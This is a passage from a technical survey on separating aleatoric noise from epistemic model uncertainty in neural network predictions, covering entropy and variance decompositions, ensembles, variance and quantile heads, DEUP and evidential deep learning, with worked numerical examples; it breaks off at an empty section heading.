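# Separating Noise from Model Uncertainty in Neural Network Predictions Without a Bayesian Weight Posterior

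## The two kinds of uncertainty and the formulas that separate them

A neural network's prediction can have two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome given the input, and would remain even with perfect knowledge of the process. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the network having learned too little to give the true outcome probabilities. Most methods treat the prediction's total uncertainty as the sum of the two.

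Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty with a coin toss and a word. Someone who speaks no Swahili and has to say whether "kichwa" means head or tail will give each answer a probability of one half, which is also the right probability for each side of a fair coin. That person can remove the doubt about the word by checking a dictionary, but can't look up how the coin will land.

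Distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is useful when a decision-maker can abstain or gather more information first, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue is often possible. They are responding to a common Bayesian argument that plain probabilities are enough because the distinction makes no difference to someone who must bet at once. Suppose a network reads a patient's scan and predicts a 50% chance of disease. If half of all patients with such scans have the disease, more scans of the same kind will not make the prediction more certain. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, say that high aleatoric uncertainty calls for richer data and not just more data. Here that means a different test, and if there isn't one, the clinic has to accept the risk. But if the network predicts 50% because it was trained on too few similar scans, collecting and labelling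 more of them should help, and until then it makes sense to refer the case to a radiologist who has seen hundreds.

Reliability engineers used this distinction before deep learning existed. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied it to large vision networks. They trained networks to label every pixel of an image and to estimate depth, and mapped the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Aleatoric uncertainty was high along object boundaries and for distant objects, while epistemic uncertainty was high on pixels that were hard to interpret. They argued that aleatoric uncertainty matters more with large image datasets, because the data remove most of the epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman later treated the distinction more generally in a survey, and warned that what counts as noise depends on the chosen inputs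 and models, a point that is still disputed.

Kendall and Gal did find one task that aleatoric uncertainty could not handle alone, which was flagging inputs unlike the training data. This task is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and epistemic uncertainty is the natural score for it. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used it as a test by training a network on one dataset and checking whether its uncertainty rose on a completely different one. The uncertainty may not rise, however. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that the calibration of most uncertainty methods holds only for test data drawn in the same way as the training data, so the response to a shift varies with the method.

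### First-order and second-order predictions

A first-order prediction is one probability distribution over the outcomes. For a classifier it is a list p of class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that sum to one. Networks learn to make such predictions by minimising a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probabilities. The usual classification loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the class that occurred, is one such rule. Another is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome with true probability q and predicted probability p, its expected value is

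q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and p = q plainly minimises it. The remainder, q(1 − q), is the variance of the outcome, which no prediction can remove. The other term is the cost of being wrong about q. In theory, then, minimising such a loss should deliver the right probabilities; in practice, as Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale (2026), in *Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification*, note, trained networks are often overconfident all the same.

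Even a perfectly trained first-order prediction cannot distinguish noise from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias. Both give heads a probability of one half. Telling them apart requires a second-order prediction, which is a distribution Q over possible first-order predictions. For a yes-or-no outcome, Q is a distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1. It is a spike at 0.5 for the fair coin and is spread out for the unknown one. The spread represents epistemic uncertainty. Averaging over Q gives a single first-order prediction and loses the spread.

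### The two decompositions

Turning the spread into a number takes a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a distribution, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, is zero if one outcome is certain and highest if all are equally likely. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Write m for the average prediction and E for an average over Q. Total uncertainty is then H(m). Anyone who learned the true p would still face an uncertainty of H(p), and since p is unknown, the usual formula takes the average, E[H(p)], as the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is whatever remains. Because mₖ = E[pₖ], it simplifies:

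H(m) − E[H(p)] = −Σ mₖ log mₖ + E[Σ pₖ log pₖ] = E[Σ pₖ log(pₖ / mₖ)]

The last expression is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the possible predictions and their mean. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the predictions agree. It also equals the mutual information between the outcome and p, meaning the amount that learning either one would reveal, on average, about the other. Hence:

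entropy of the average prediction = average entropy (aleatoric) + mutual information (epistemic)

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues derived both this split and one based on variance for Bayesian networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017). The first has since become standard, though Wimmer, Sale and colleagues dispute that its two terms measure the kinds of uncertainty they are named for in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022).

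The variance version suits numerical outcomes. Let each first-order prediction have a mean μ and a variance σ². The expected square of the outcome under one prediction is σ² + μ², so

Var(Y) = E[σ² + μ²] − (E[μ])² = E[σ²] + Var(μ)

Total variance is the average of the predicted variances (aleatoric uncertainty) plus the variance of the predicted means (epistemic uncertainty). Kendall and Gal compute both parts by running a network several times with random variations, with each run giving a mean and a variance.

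The two decompositions largely agree when every prediction is close to a Gaussian of constant variance. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) connects them in this case with an approximation, in which mutual information is roughly ½ log(1 + Var(μ)/E[σ²]). They differ when predictions share a mean but not a shape, and *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason to prefer entropy for outcomes with several peaks. For example, of two equally probable predictions for a number, one might give −1 or +1 with equal chances and the other 0 for certain. Both means are 0, so the epistemic variance is 0. But the predictions have no possible outcome in common, so a single observation would show which is right, and the mutual information is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two equally probable predictions.

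### A worked example

Two networks might both have an average prediction of 0.5 for a yes-or-no outcome. Every prediction sampled from network A's second-order distribution is 0.5. For network B, half the samples are 0.9 and half are 0.1.

| | Aleatoric entropy (nats) | Epistemic entropy (nats) | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: all samples 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
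| B: half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Both networks have the same total uncertainty, 0.693 nats in entropy and 0.25 in variance. For network B, the entropy of a 0.9 prediction is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325, and a 0.1 prediction has the same entropy, which leaves 0.368 for the epistemic part. In variance, the aleatoric part is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for each sample, and each prediction lies 0.4 from the average, so the epistemic part is 0.4² = 0.16. The epistemic share is therefore 53% in entropy and 64% in variance.

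Now suppose someone observes one outcome for this input, and it is a yes. Nothing changes for network A. For network B, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the 0.9 prediction from 0.5 to 0.9, and the average prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.82. The entropy over which prediction is right falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats. This drop of 0.368 nats is exactly the epistemic part, and a no would have shifted the weights the other way and produced the same drop. Epistemic uncertainty is reducible in this sense, which makes the epistemic part appealing for active learning, where an algorithm picks the inputs for which to request labels.

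Depeweg and colleagues tested this on three small simulated problems, choosing new points by either mutual information or total entropy. After 150 rounds, selection by mutual information gave a better test log-likelihood on a curve with uneven noise (−1.79 against −1.92) and on a simulated control task (1.18 against 0.57). The two methods scored nearly the same (−2.04 against −2.06) on a curve whose outcomes fall on one of two branches, because total and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell together. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore helps when noise and epistemic uncertainty are high in different places. However, the networks had two hidden layers of 20 units, small enough to make a good approximation to the Bayesian answer computationally feasible.

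### Where the second-order prediction comes from

In a Bayesian neural network it comes from the weights. One begins with a prior distribution p(θ) over the weights θ, and Bayes' rule turns it into the weight posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data D:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

Each setting of the weights gives one first-order prediction for an input, so drawing weights from the posterior is equivalent to drawing predictions from Q. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows, the predictions converge, and the epistemic uncertainty shrinks. The posterior is hard to compute because it requires p(D), an integral over every possible setting of what may be millions of weights, which has no closed form. Some approximations replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, such as an independent Gaussian for each weight. Others use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random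 walk that visits weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability without computing p(D).

Such walks can be very slow. To approximate the true posterior of a 20-layer image classifier as closely as possible, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, spread the computation over 512 of Google's TPU chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, call the slowness of sampling a misconception and report that, from a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as the ordinary training before it. Their examples include image networks of 11 to 73 million weights and 218 million of the 8 billion weights in a Llama 3 language model. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is more cautious, because a chain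 can look settled long before it is. The posterior of a large network is therefore hard to compute and to check, which is a reason to do without it, but it is not impossible to compute.

Neither decomposition requires weights, though. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* writes both with an auxiliary random variable in place of the weights, and *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) states the entropy version for any mixture of predictions. As the latter paper explains, the decomposition depends only on the prediction. Any Q therefore yields two numbers, but they describe the real noise only if Q is correctly related to real outcomes. A Bayesian can use Bayes' rule to justify Q if the prior and the model are sound. A method without a weight posterior needs its own second-order distribution, or some other quantity that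 grows with ignorance, and a reason to trust it.

Two popular techniques, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, sit between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods. A deep ensemble is a set of networks, typically five to ten, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction with different randomly chosen units switched off each time. The entropy formula applies to both exactly as it does to posterior samples, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) treats all three alike. Kendall and Gal interpret dropout as an approximate posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found it more plausible to call it an ensemble with shared weights, because a sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the data, and a dropout rate fixed in advance does not. They proposed deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks.

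Whether deep ensembles are Bayesian is still disputed. Izmailov and colleagues found that ensemble predictions were closer to those of a near-exact posterior than the predictions of standard variational inference were, but still differed from them. According to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), adding members does not remove the difference, because each member settles in a local peak of the posterior. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues for a link through a prior fitted to the data. Jain and Bates justify ensembles without starting from a posterior. They retrain networks on randomly reweighted copies of the data, prove that the resulting disagreement approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the data grow, and separate the share due to the data from the share due to random seeds. In their experiments, most of the disagreement comes from the seeds,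 which are what an ensemble varies. The proof assumes that the data determine the weights uniquely, which is false for neural networks because swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, so the justification rests more on the experiments than on the theorem.

Methods that, in the words of Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, bypass the posterior "altogether" draw on four substitutes:

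- Output heads are final layers that each produce one kind of output. Extra heads can give a noise variance, an expected error or the parameters of Q itself, all in one pass through the network.
- Distances measure how far an input lies from the training data, usually in the network's internal features. They yield a stand-in for the epistemic part with no Q behind it, so the noise estimate has to come from elsewhere.
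- Sampled perturbations are random changes to the input, the features, the weights or an auxiliary noise variable. The varying predictions then serve as draws from Q.
- Repeated labels are several independent labels for the same input. Their disagreement exposes the randomness of the outcome directly, which a single label cannot do.

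## Output heads that predict noise and output heads that predict error

The substitute for a weight posterior that takes the least computation is an extra output. A regression network normally gives one number for each input, its prediction of the mean outcome. In 1994 Nix and Weigend added a second output, a variance that can differ from input to input, and most later work on noise in neural regression uses their design. This variance measures how far outcomes fall from the predicted mean, so it includes any error in that mean as well as noise. Even so, researchers usually treat all of it as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty.

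### The variance head

Training treats each outcome y as a draw from a Gaussian with the predicted mean μ and variance σ². The loss is the negative log-likelihood, minus the logarithm of the density that this Gaussian gives to y. Apart from a constant, it is

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The network can learn the noise variance without noise labels. Raising the predicted variance shrinks the squared-error term of the loss but increases the log-variance term, so a high variance lowers the total loss only where errors are large. Kendall and Gal have the network output log σ² instead of σ², which keeps the variance positive and avoids dividing by zero.

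The derivative of the loss with respect to the variance is [σ² − (y − μ)²] / (2σ⁴). Averaged over the possible outcomes for an input, it is zero when σ² equals the expected squared residual, E[(y − μ)²]. If the true mean is f and the true noise variance is v, that is

E[(y − μ)²] = v + (f − μ)²

Suppose the true noise variance is 1 and the predicted mean is off by 2. The head then learns a variance of 1 + 2² = 5, because this gives an average loss of 1.30, compared with 2.50 for the true noise variance. The learned variance is a sensible measure of total uncertainty. A 95% prediction interval based on it contains about 99% of outcomes, while one based on the true noise variance contains 48%, because it is narrow and in the wrong place. However, it is a mistake to treat the whole learned variance as noise, since 4 of the 5 comes from the error in the predicted mean.

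Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derived this bias and tried to reduce it by removing noise from the labels. Their method estimates a noise value for each training example, forces these values to average zero, and subtracts them from the labels before computing the loss. With a constant noise level and plenty of data, the estimate approaches the true noise variance plus the variance of the predicted mean's error across inputs. Suppose the true noise variance is 1. If the predicted mean is 2 too high everywhere, the method recovers the correct variance. But if it is 2 too high on half the inputs and 2 too low on the rest, the errors already average zero and the estimate is still 5. Zhang and colleagues describe their estimator as closer to the truth but still biased.

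### Training problems and their remedies

The predicted variance also affects how well the network learns the mean. The derivative of the loss with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/σ², so inputs with a high predicted variance have less influence. Kendall and Gal count this as an advantage, since wrong labels do less damage. But when the variance is high because the mean is wrong, the reduced influence is harmful because it slows the correction of the mean. In the example above, the average gradient towards the true mean is 2/5 = 0.4, compared with 2 if the variance were 1.

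Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, demonstrated this problem on a sine wave with almost no noise. A network trained on squared error fitted the wave in 100,000 updates, but one trained with the Gaussian loss still had part of it wrong after 10 million. The network with the Gaussian loss first learned roughly a straight line, with a variance that matched the residuals. Where the fit then improved, the variance fell, and those inputs came to dominate training. The weight of a badly fitted input dropped to about a hundredth of what it would be under equal weighting. On a dataset of moving objects, training neglected the most important points, those that recorded non-trivial physical interactions.

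Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ raised to the power 2β and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. β = 0 gives the original loss, and β = 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. Seitzer and colleagues found 0.5 the best compromise. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, object that even with β = 1, the variance head alters the layers it shares with the mean. They also block the variance head's gradients to those layers, and prove that the mean then trains exactly as it would in a network without a variance head.

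This protects the mean estimate but may make the variance estimate worse. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, point out that layers trained only for the mean may discard information that the variance depends on. For example, if one input variable determines the mean and another determines the noise, training for the mean does not require the network to keep information about the second.

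Large networks have the opposite problem and predict too little variance. A network with enough weights can fit every training point exactly, including the noise. The training residuals go to zero, and the loss pushes the predicted variance towards zero at an accelerating rate. The identity above applies to outcomes that the network has not memorised. From memorised outcomes, the head learns almost nothing about the noise or the misfit.

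One answer is regularisation, which adds penalties that keep the learned functions simple. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, prove that the loss has no finite minimum without regularisation, and that penalising only the mean or only the variance is not enough. As they changed the penalties, their models switched sharply between fitting every point with no noise and predicting a nearly flat mean with everything else as noise. Useful solutions lay in a fairly narrow region between the two, and repeated runs varied a lot. The data were the same throughout, which makes it very hard to read the variance as a property of the data. Their analysis makes the search for useful solutions easier by reducing the two penalty strengths to one setting.

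Jordahn and colleagues prefer to fit the variance on held-out data, as Nix and Weigend had already recommended for small networks. They train an ordinary network for the mean, freeze it, and then fit linear variance heads to its intermediate layers. On the internal energies of small molecules in the QM9 dataset, this gave a test negative log-likelihood of −3.46, where lower is better, against −2.98 for the best network trained with both heads together. It did worse on polarisability (−1.04 against −1.40). They mostly did not see the slow learning that Seitzer and colleagues describe, and found that many older methods work well if they are trained for long enough and their variances are then recalibrated on held-out data. Overfitting therefore looks like a more general problem than slow learning for large networks.

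Fitting the variance to held-out data makes it reflect the size of the error more accurately but does not show where the error comes from. Jordahn and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted variance includes all of the residual error and treats it as aleatoric. In the example, a head fitted to held-out outcomes learns a value of 5, which matches the formula.

### Noise on the logits

Kendall and Gal proposed a counterpart to the variance head for classifiers, even though a classifier has no residual to square and its class probabilities already express uncertainty about the outcome. An ordinary classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Kendall and Gal add a second head that outputs a noise level for each logit. The network adds random Gaussian noise to the logits many times, applies softmax each time and averages the results.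 The loss is minus the logarithm of the average probability for the observed class. Sampling takes little compute because the network repeats only the noise and softmax steps.

In *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification*, Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2021) suppose that every class has a hidden score plus random noise, and that the class with the highest total becomes the label. If the noise terms are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the ordinary softmax classifier. Gaussian noise can instead vary between classes and be correlated, which suits photographs whose annotators confuse two breeds of dog but never mistake a dog for an elephant. Picking the highest total has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a softmax with a temperature that controls its sharpness. According to *A Simple Probabilistic Method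 for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), Kendall and Gal's model is the special case with a temperature of 1.

The extra flexibility improved accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. Collier and colleagues' standard network classified 76.7% of validation images correctly. Modelling independent Gaussian noise raised this to 78.7%, and modelling correlated noise raised it to 79.3%. The correlated-noise network also learned a strong correlation between the noise for the Appenzeller and the Entlebucher, two Swiss dog breeds that look alike.

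Better accuracy does not show that the noise level is correct, and a single label per image cannot determine it. With two classes and a logit difference of 2, the first class has a probability of 0.88 without noise. If noise adds 3 to the difference or subtracts 3 from it with equal chances, the probability is either 0.99 or 0.27, and the average is 0.63. A noiseless difference of 0.54 also gives 0.63, and therefore the same loss for any label. The noise level can change how the network learns and generalises, but at any one input the labels constrain only the average probability. *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise* (2023) adds that the loss doesn't down-weight noisy examples in the way the Gaussian regression loss does, and proposes a likelihood that down-weights them more directly.

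The variation between the probabilities 0.99 and 0.27 represents label noise, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a second-order prediction and put them into the entropy decomposition, which would give a positive epistemic part. A network with a variance head or a logit-noise head makes only one first-order prediction for each input once the noise is averaged out. Its second-order distribution is a spike, so both decompositions give an epistemic part of zero. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, get an epistemic part by repeating the whole procedure under 30 random dropout masks. Averaging over the logit noise gives one prediction per mask, and only the disagreement between masks counts as epistemic.

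### What an ensemble of variance heads misses

The usual way to add an epistemic estimate in regression is to apply the variance decomposition to an ensemble whose members each predict a mean and a variance. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) argue in their International Conference on Machine Learning paper, *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, that neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic part of this decomposition is what its name suggests.

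They start from the standard decomposition of prediction error. Averaged over the training sets one might have drawn and the random seeds one might have used, the expected squared error is

noise + bias² + variance

The bias is the difference between the average prediction and the true mean, and the variance is the spread of predictions around their average. Both come from not knowing the true mean, so both should count as epistemic. Disagreement between models can reveal at most the variance, because models that make the same mistake agree with each other. The variance heads' noise estimates include the bias.

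The earlier example shows what can happen if each variance head learns the expected squared residual around its own mean:

| Errors in the members' means | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate | True noise | Squared error of the average mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All 2 too high | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Half 2 too high, half 2 too low | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

When all members are 2 too high, the ensemble treats their shared error as noise and estimates zero model uncertainty. In the last row, the average prediction is correct, but the total uncertainty is 9 because it counts the members' errors twice, once in their variances and again in their disagreement. The aleatoric estimate therefore includes any error in the individual members' fits, whether or not they share it.

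Large networks can in principle approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, but Jiménez and colleagues argue that finite data and regularisation prevent this in practice, so bias remains. Weight decay, early stopping and dropout all make the fitted function smoother, which reduces variance and increases bias. A stronger penalty can therefore lower the epistemic estimate while making the prediction worse. Changing the training loss, for example to β-NLL, can improve the predicted mean and so reduce the misfit, but the predicted variance still converges to noise plus squared misfit.

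To test this, they generated data from a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. An ensemble of ten small networks failed to follow the oscillations. On the left it estimated substantial noise and little epistemic uncertainty, nearly the reverse of the truth. Increasing the training set from 100 to 500 points reduced its average error in the noise level from 0.235 to 0.122, but the overestimate on the left persisted. At 500 points its epistemic variance was 0.004, while its average bias was 0.100, which is 0.010 when squared. The experiments show that bias contaminates the noise estimate, but they compare methods and amounts of data without varying the strength of regularisation, so the claim that regularisation is to blame rests on the theoretical argument.

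Their second complaint is that different methods capture different parts of the variance. Predictions vary with the training set (data uncertainty) and, for a given training set, with the random seed (procedural uncertainty). To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from the known process and trained ten networks on each. The spread over all 200 networks gives a reference for the full variance. The deep ensemble roughly matched the procedural part but missed the data part, as expected, since all its members see the same data. At 500 training points, its epistemic variance was 0.004, compared with a reference value of 0.013. Bootstrap ensembles also fell short, although they should do better because they train each member on a resampled copy of the data.

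They repeated the exercise on the durations of New York taxi trips, splitting 1.2 million records into 100 separate training sets and training five networks on each. The epistemic variances were as follows:

| Method | Average epistemic variance |
|---|---|
| Reference, data and procedural parts | 0.0129 |
| Reference, procedural part only | 0.0096 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.0083 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.0106 |
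| Laplace approximation | 0.0137 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.1148 |

The Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, two ways of approximating a weight posterior, both gave more variance than the reference here, in one case nine times as much. Jiménez and colleagues attribute such high values to a failure to learn the underlying function. Even so, the results fit badly with their advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove, advice that suits ensembles and dropout better.

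The taxi data also support the argument about bias less strongly. The ensemble's average noise variance was 0.1222, only 0.0004 above the assumed truth, although the gap was wider where the predictions were most biased. The assumed truth came from variance heads trained on the full dataset, which was 100 times larger, so it would include any misfit that the extra data had not removed. In principle, then, bias always contaminates the noise estimate, and the effect is large where the predicted mean is badly wrong, but it can be small on average when noise dominates. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that current epistemic estimates are fit for high-stakes use only if users fully understand these limits.

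### Predicting the error and subtracting the noise

If the predicted variance includes squared misfit anyway, one could deliberately predict the whole error and then subtract the noise. *DEUP: Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach. It defines epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, the expected loss of the trained model at an input minus that of the best possible predictor. With squared error and a true noise variance v, the expected loss is v + (f − μ)² and the best possible loss is v, so the excess risk is the squared misfit, (f − μ)². For a classifier with logarithmic loss, the excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities and the predicted ones. This measure includes all of the model's bias and doesn't require a second-order distribution.

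With a fixed dataset the method has five steps:

1. Train the main model on the training set.
2. Run it on held-out examples and record the loss on each.
3. Train a second model to predict that loss from the input. Since it minimises squared error, it learns the expected loss e(x).
4. Obtain an estimate a(x) of the noise from some other source.
5. Report u(x) = e(x) − a(x) as the epistemic uncertainty.

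In the running example, the second model learns 5 and the noise estimate is 1, so the epistemic part is 4. A variance head fitted to held-out data would also have learned 5. The two heads estimate the same quantity under squared loss, and DEUP differs by adding a separate noise estimate.

Lahlou and colleagues give three ways to set the noise estimate a(x). In a computer simulation without randomness, the noise is known to be zero. In a laboratory, one can repeat a measurement at the same input and use the variance of the results, or use the instrument's stated margin of error. If neither is possible, they set a(x) to zero and use the whole predicted loss as a cautious upper bound on the epistemic part. This still ranks inputs correctly if the noise is about the same everywhere, but otherwise it will send a learner to collect data where outcomes are merely random. They set a(x) to zero in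 several of their own experiments, so those experiments test the error predictor but not the subtraction. A variance head trained alongside the main model is a poor source for a(x), because it also learns 5, and subtracting that leaves an epistemic part of 0.

Any error in the noise estimate a(x) causes an equal and opposite error in the epistemic estimate u(x). This hardly matters when the misfit is large, but the error can exceed a small misfit. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance 1 and the predicted mean is off by 0.1, so that the true epistemic part is 0.01 and the expected loss is 1.01. A noise estimate of 0.95 then gives an epistemic part of 0.06, six times the true value, and a noise estimate of 1.05 gives −0.04, which is impossible. The predicted loss also has errors. Individual squared residuals have a standard deviation of about 1.4 in this example, so estimating their average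 to within 0.01 would take about 20,000 held-out outcomes at similar inputs. DEUP is therefore better suited to finding large mistakes than to measuring small ones.

The error predictor needs held-out examples because the main model has already fitted the training outcomes, so an error predictor trained on those losses would learn that errors are small. The held-out examples must also resemble the inputs the main model will receive, since the error predictor, like the main model, extrapolates on new kinds of input. An advantage of DEUP is that developers can include any labelled examples they have from a shifted distribution, to train the error predictor for that shift.

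A system that chooses its own data, as in active learning, doesn't need a separate held-out set, because it can record the loss on each new example before training on it. But recorded losses go out of date as retraining reduces the error near the new example. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor extra inputs that describe the current state of knowledge, such as the density of training data near x and the variance of an ensemble or a Gaussian process (a model that derives a standard deviation for each prediction from assumptions about smoothness). They found that x alone was not enough. In such settings DEUP partly depends on the signals it is supposed to improve on, and uses the recorded losses to correct their scale.

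That correction can be valuable. In one of the paper's examples, a Gaussian process was fitted to data on both sides of a gap, and its standard deviation inside the gap was far too small to cover the true curve. After five more points were added, its estimated uncertainty was almost zero everywhere. An error predictor trained to relate the Gaussian process's variances to its actual errors gave much larger values in the gap. The same approach could help an ensemble whose members all share a mistake, if some held-out examples expose it.

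### Quantile heads and orthonormal certificates

*Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2018) uses a different pair of heads. The noise head predicts quantiles, the values below which given fractions of outcomes fall. It receives the input and a level τ between 0 and 1, and trains on the pinball loss, which is τ times the size of the error when the outcome is above the prediction and 1 − τ times the size when it is below. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the prediction is the probability of an outcome below the prediction, minus τ. This is zero at the τ-quantile, so the expected loss is lowest there. Training draws τ at random so that one network learns every quantile. The distance between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles measures aleatoric uncertainty.

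Unlike a single Gaussian, quantiles can describe skewed noise, but a network too smooth to follow the true curve still has to widen its interval to cover the outcomes. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz assume that the error from an inflexible model is negligible in deep networks. Jiménez and colleagues agree for networks that can approximate any function, but the assumption does not cover bias from finite data and regularisation. Of the methods tested on eight small benchmark datasets, only the quantile head and an ordinary Gaussian variance head produced well-calibrated 95% intervals every time. Good coverage is weak evidence that a head has separated noise from model error, since the inflated variance in the running example also covered the outcomes.

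The epistemic head consists of orthonormal certificates, which are linear functions of the network's internal features. Training pushes their outputs toward zero on every training example, while a penalty keeps them at unit length and at right angles to each other so that they can't all become zero. The epistemic score of a new input is the sum of their squared outputs. With squared error, the certificates align with the directions in which the training features vary least, so an input that departs from the training data in those directions gets a high score.

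Suppose two features are always equal in the training data. One certificate will compute their difference divided by √2, and the score is the square of that value. An input with features 3 and 1 scores 2, but an input with features 100 and 100 scores 0, even if it is far from all the training data. The certificates can only detect departures from patterns that hold in the training features. They also don't use the outcomes, so the score measures unfamiliarity, not error. It can't be added to an interval width to get a total uncertainty, because the width is in minutes and the score is a squared feature value. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz note that their two scores have different units and leave open how to combine them.

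## Output heads that predict a distribution over probabilities

The extra heads described so far predict noise or error, but none produces a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities. Evidential deep learning trains one network to output the parameters of such a distribution. Closed-form formulas then give both the noise and the model uncertainty, in the same units, after a single forward pass.

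### From scores to evidence

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced a classifier's softmax with a function that only sets negative values to zero. They treated each output eₖ as evidence, a number of imaginary observations of class k. The second-order prediction is a Dirichlet distribution, the standard distribution over lists of probabilities, with one parameter per class:

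αₖ = eₖ + 1

The Dirichlet density is proportional to the product of the terms pₖ raised to the power αₖ − 1. Its parameters behave like counts under Bayes' rule. If every parameter starts at 1, all lists of probabilities are equally likely. Each observation of class k then adds 1 to αₖ, which gives another Dirichlet. An output of 40 for one class therefore describes what someone would believe after seeing that class 39 times for the same input, although the training data may contain no such repeats.

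With K classes and S for the sum of the parameters, the main quantities are:

- Mean probability of class k: mₖ = αₖ / S
- Vacuity: K / S
- Variance of the probability of class k: mₖ(1 − mₖ) / (S + 1)
- Mutual information: H(m) − Σ mₖ [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1)]

Vacuity is the share of the total count S that comes from the prior. It is 1 without evidence and approaches 0 as evidence grows. In an example from Sensoy and colleagues, a network has 40 units of evidence for one of ten classes and none for the others. S is then 50, the vacuity is 0.2 and the mean probability of the favoured class is 41/50 = 0.82. In the last formula, ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. When αₖ and S are whole numbers, the bracket equals the sum 1/(αₖ + 1) + … + 1/S.

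With two classes the Dirichlet is called a Beta distribution. Beta(1,1) has no evidence, while Beta(50,50) has 49 units for each class. Both predict 0.5:

| | Vacuity | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric entropy (nats) | Epistemic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 1 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Beta(50,50) | 0.02 | 0.248 | 0.0025 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

*Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) lists the ability to tell these two cases apart as one advantage of such heads.

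However, the measures give different results when there is no evidence. The vacuity of Beta(1,1) is 1, yet the entropy decomposition attributes 72% of its uncertainty to noise, because a flat distribution includes many first-order predictions that are themselves uncertain. With ten classes and no evidence, the figure is 84%. On an unfamiliar input, the aleatoric estimate therefore comes from the prior and provides no information about the real noise.

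### Losses that determine the amount of evidence

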